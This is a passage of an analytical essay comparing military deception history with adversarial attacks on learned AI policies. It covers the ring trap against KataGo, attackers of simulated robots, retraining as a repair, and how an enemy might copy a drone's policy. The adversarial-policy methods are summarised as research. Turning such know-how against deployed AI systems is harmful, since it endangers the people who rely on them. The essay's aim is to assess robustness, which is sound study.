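Crews in several of the earlier cases noticed that something was wrong and adapted, sometimes within days. This lesson does not hold for a frozen policy acting alone, because it does not learn from its losses. The Go program KataGo lost 1,048 games in a row to the same kind of trap. A human player would surely have become suspicious within the first few. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of a game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

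Scharre's example of a person noticing an error is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a computer system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system. A machine programmed to pass on every warning would have reported an attack.

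Petrov's case, though, makes human oversight look more reliable than it is. The Patriot crews of 2003 could also have questioned their computer, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust it. An operator is a useful check only if he has enough time and independent information to question the machine.

Engineers could also try to make a machine recognize unusual situations. Gleave and colleagues found that their attackers produced unusual patterns of activity inside the victims' networks, which an alarm might detect. But in one of the contests, some ordinary opponents produced patterns almost as unusual, so there might be many false alarms. The researchers didn't build an alarm, so it's unclear how well one would work.

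### One flaw in every copy

Military units usually differ, which limits how many of them a single trick can fool. In 1999, for example, some Serbian batteries moved constantly and survived, while others didn't. Scharre argues that because people tend to behave differently, thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Identical machines can all make the same mistake because they run the same software.

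For example, suppose an army has 100 batteries and the enemy tries a trick that has a 10 percent chance of fooling any given crew. If the crews respond independently, about ten will fail, and the chance that all of them will is practically zero. Now suppose 100 machines run one policy, which has a 10 percent chance of containing the flaw that the trick exploits. Ten machines still fail on average, but there is a 90 percent chance that none fail and a 10 percent chance that they all do. An army could make up for ten lost batteries with the other ninety, but losing all 100 at once could lose it the campaign.

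A shared flaw is more dangerous in weapons that can act for longer without supervision. Scharre compares HARM, the American anti-radiation missile, with Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and dives into them. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes toward a target that someone chose. Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find the wrong radar. Operators who learn of a fault can stop launching either weapon, but they may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air.

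The contrast between people and machines can be overstated. Crews with the same drill often make the same mistake, and many Syrian batteries fired at decoys on the same afternoon in 1982. Identical machines will all fail only if they all meet the conditions that expose the flaw.

Armies might restore some variety by fielding several separately trained policies, though the evidence for this is encouraging but mixed. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker beat Leela Zero, another very strong Go program, in only 6.1 percent of games, and a third program, ELF OpenGo, in 3.5 percent. But people who had learned the ring trap could use it to beat both programs and two others. The programs evidently shared the weakness, although the attacker had learned to exploit it in a way that worked mainly against KataGo.

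### Retraining as a repair

Iraqi crews in 1991 could protect their radars within days because they only had to switch them off. The owner of a learned policy can fix a fault just as quickly if they can state it and write a rule to avoid it, as Wang and colleagues did with passing. The ring trap was harder to describe in a rule, so KataGo's developers retrained the program. From mid-December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with the trap already under way. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move.

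Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, using about half as much computing as it had used before. Its win rate recovered to 47 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5 percent when KataGo searched 100,000. The attacker still used a ring, but in a slightly different way. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested further defenses for Go programs, and new attacks overcame those too.

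The simulated robots followed much the same pattern. Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's success rate to about 10 percent, but a runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker. A runner retrained against both kept more of that ability but still lost to the ordinary blocker somewhat more often than before retraining. New attackers then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original runner.

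In more recent work, retraining also helped only partly or had drawbacks. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on learned players in the strategy game StarCraft II. When the researchers retrained the victims against three attackers, training never settled on a stable policy, and the victims played significantly worse when nobody was attacking them. In *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), a study of simulated drones avoiding moving obstacles, training against attacks made collisions less of a problem but led the drones to plan less efficient routes. The literature review in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the vulnerability of such policies as broad and persistent.

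But a repair can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last. New attackers could no longer beat the retrained runners by confusing them from a distance. They had to lie in the runners' way and trip them, which a designer would probably find easier to anticipate. Each additional win against the retrained KataGo also took more computing, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training might eventually make exploiting the program require an impractical amount of it. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports a better result from other two-player games. Retraining victims against that study's attackers made them substantially more resilient, even to attackers produced by different methods.

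The lesson that new orders fix the fault therefore holds only partly for machines with learned policies. Machines do have an advantage once a fix exists, because their owner can copy it to all of them instead of training each crew separately.

### What a real attacker would lack

Nearly all these experiments gave the attacker more access to the victim than an enemy in war might have. Gleave and colleagues' attackers had unlimited opportunities to watch their victims act. The attackers of KataGo could feed any board position into its network and see the response. Egypt could study Israel's tank doctrine from the 1967 war, but a learned policy has no written doctrine to study, and even its designers may not be able to predict what it would do in a new situation.

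An enemy might get access in other ways. *Meta Policy Switching* suggests that an attacker could infer a drone's policy from unencrypted broadcasts of its position and speed, by training a second network to imitate it. Military drones don't have to make such broadcasts in combat, but an enemy could track them by radar, with less precision. Capturing a drone intact would be more useful. An enemy who knew that the acoustic torpedo steered toward noise could defeat it, but one facing a learned policy might not know what to try until he had a copy to experiment on. Go players could beat KataGo without a copy, but only after someone who had one discovered the trap.

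Owners could also replace the policy before an enemy finished studying it. An attacker trained against the latest version of KataGo, a Go program, worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through the program's training, but poorly against a much earlier one. Frequent updates might therefore make some of an enemy's preparation useless, although each update would need testing and could introduce new flaws.

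Real attackers also have less control over what the victim perceives. Gleave and colleagues' method did poorly in a wrestling contest between four-legged robots, where the attacker controlled 15 of the numbers the victim observed. It did better with humanoid robots, where the attacker controlled 24. The rules still limited the attacker, because a wrestler who fell lost immediately. It resorted to kneeling, which beat one victim 88 percent of the time but beat two others only 62 and 45 percent of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. An aircraft is similarly limited. It can't make every movement that might confuse a drone, because it also has to stay in the air and reach its target.

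A simulated attacker loses nothing by failing a million times during training, and it usually faces one opponent with one kind of sensor. A pilot who tries an odd maneuver against a learned defense risks his life, and a nearby gun crew may shoot him down even if the maneuver works. Unmanned decoys would reduce that risk, as they did in the Bekaa Valley. These experiments are good evidence that highly capable learned policies can have serious hidden flaws. But none of them involved air combat, so they are weak evidence about how often an enemy would find a flaw in time to use it.
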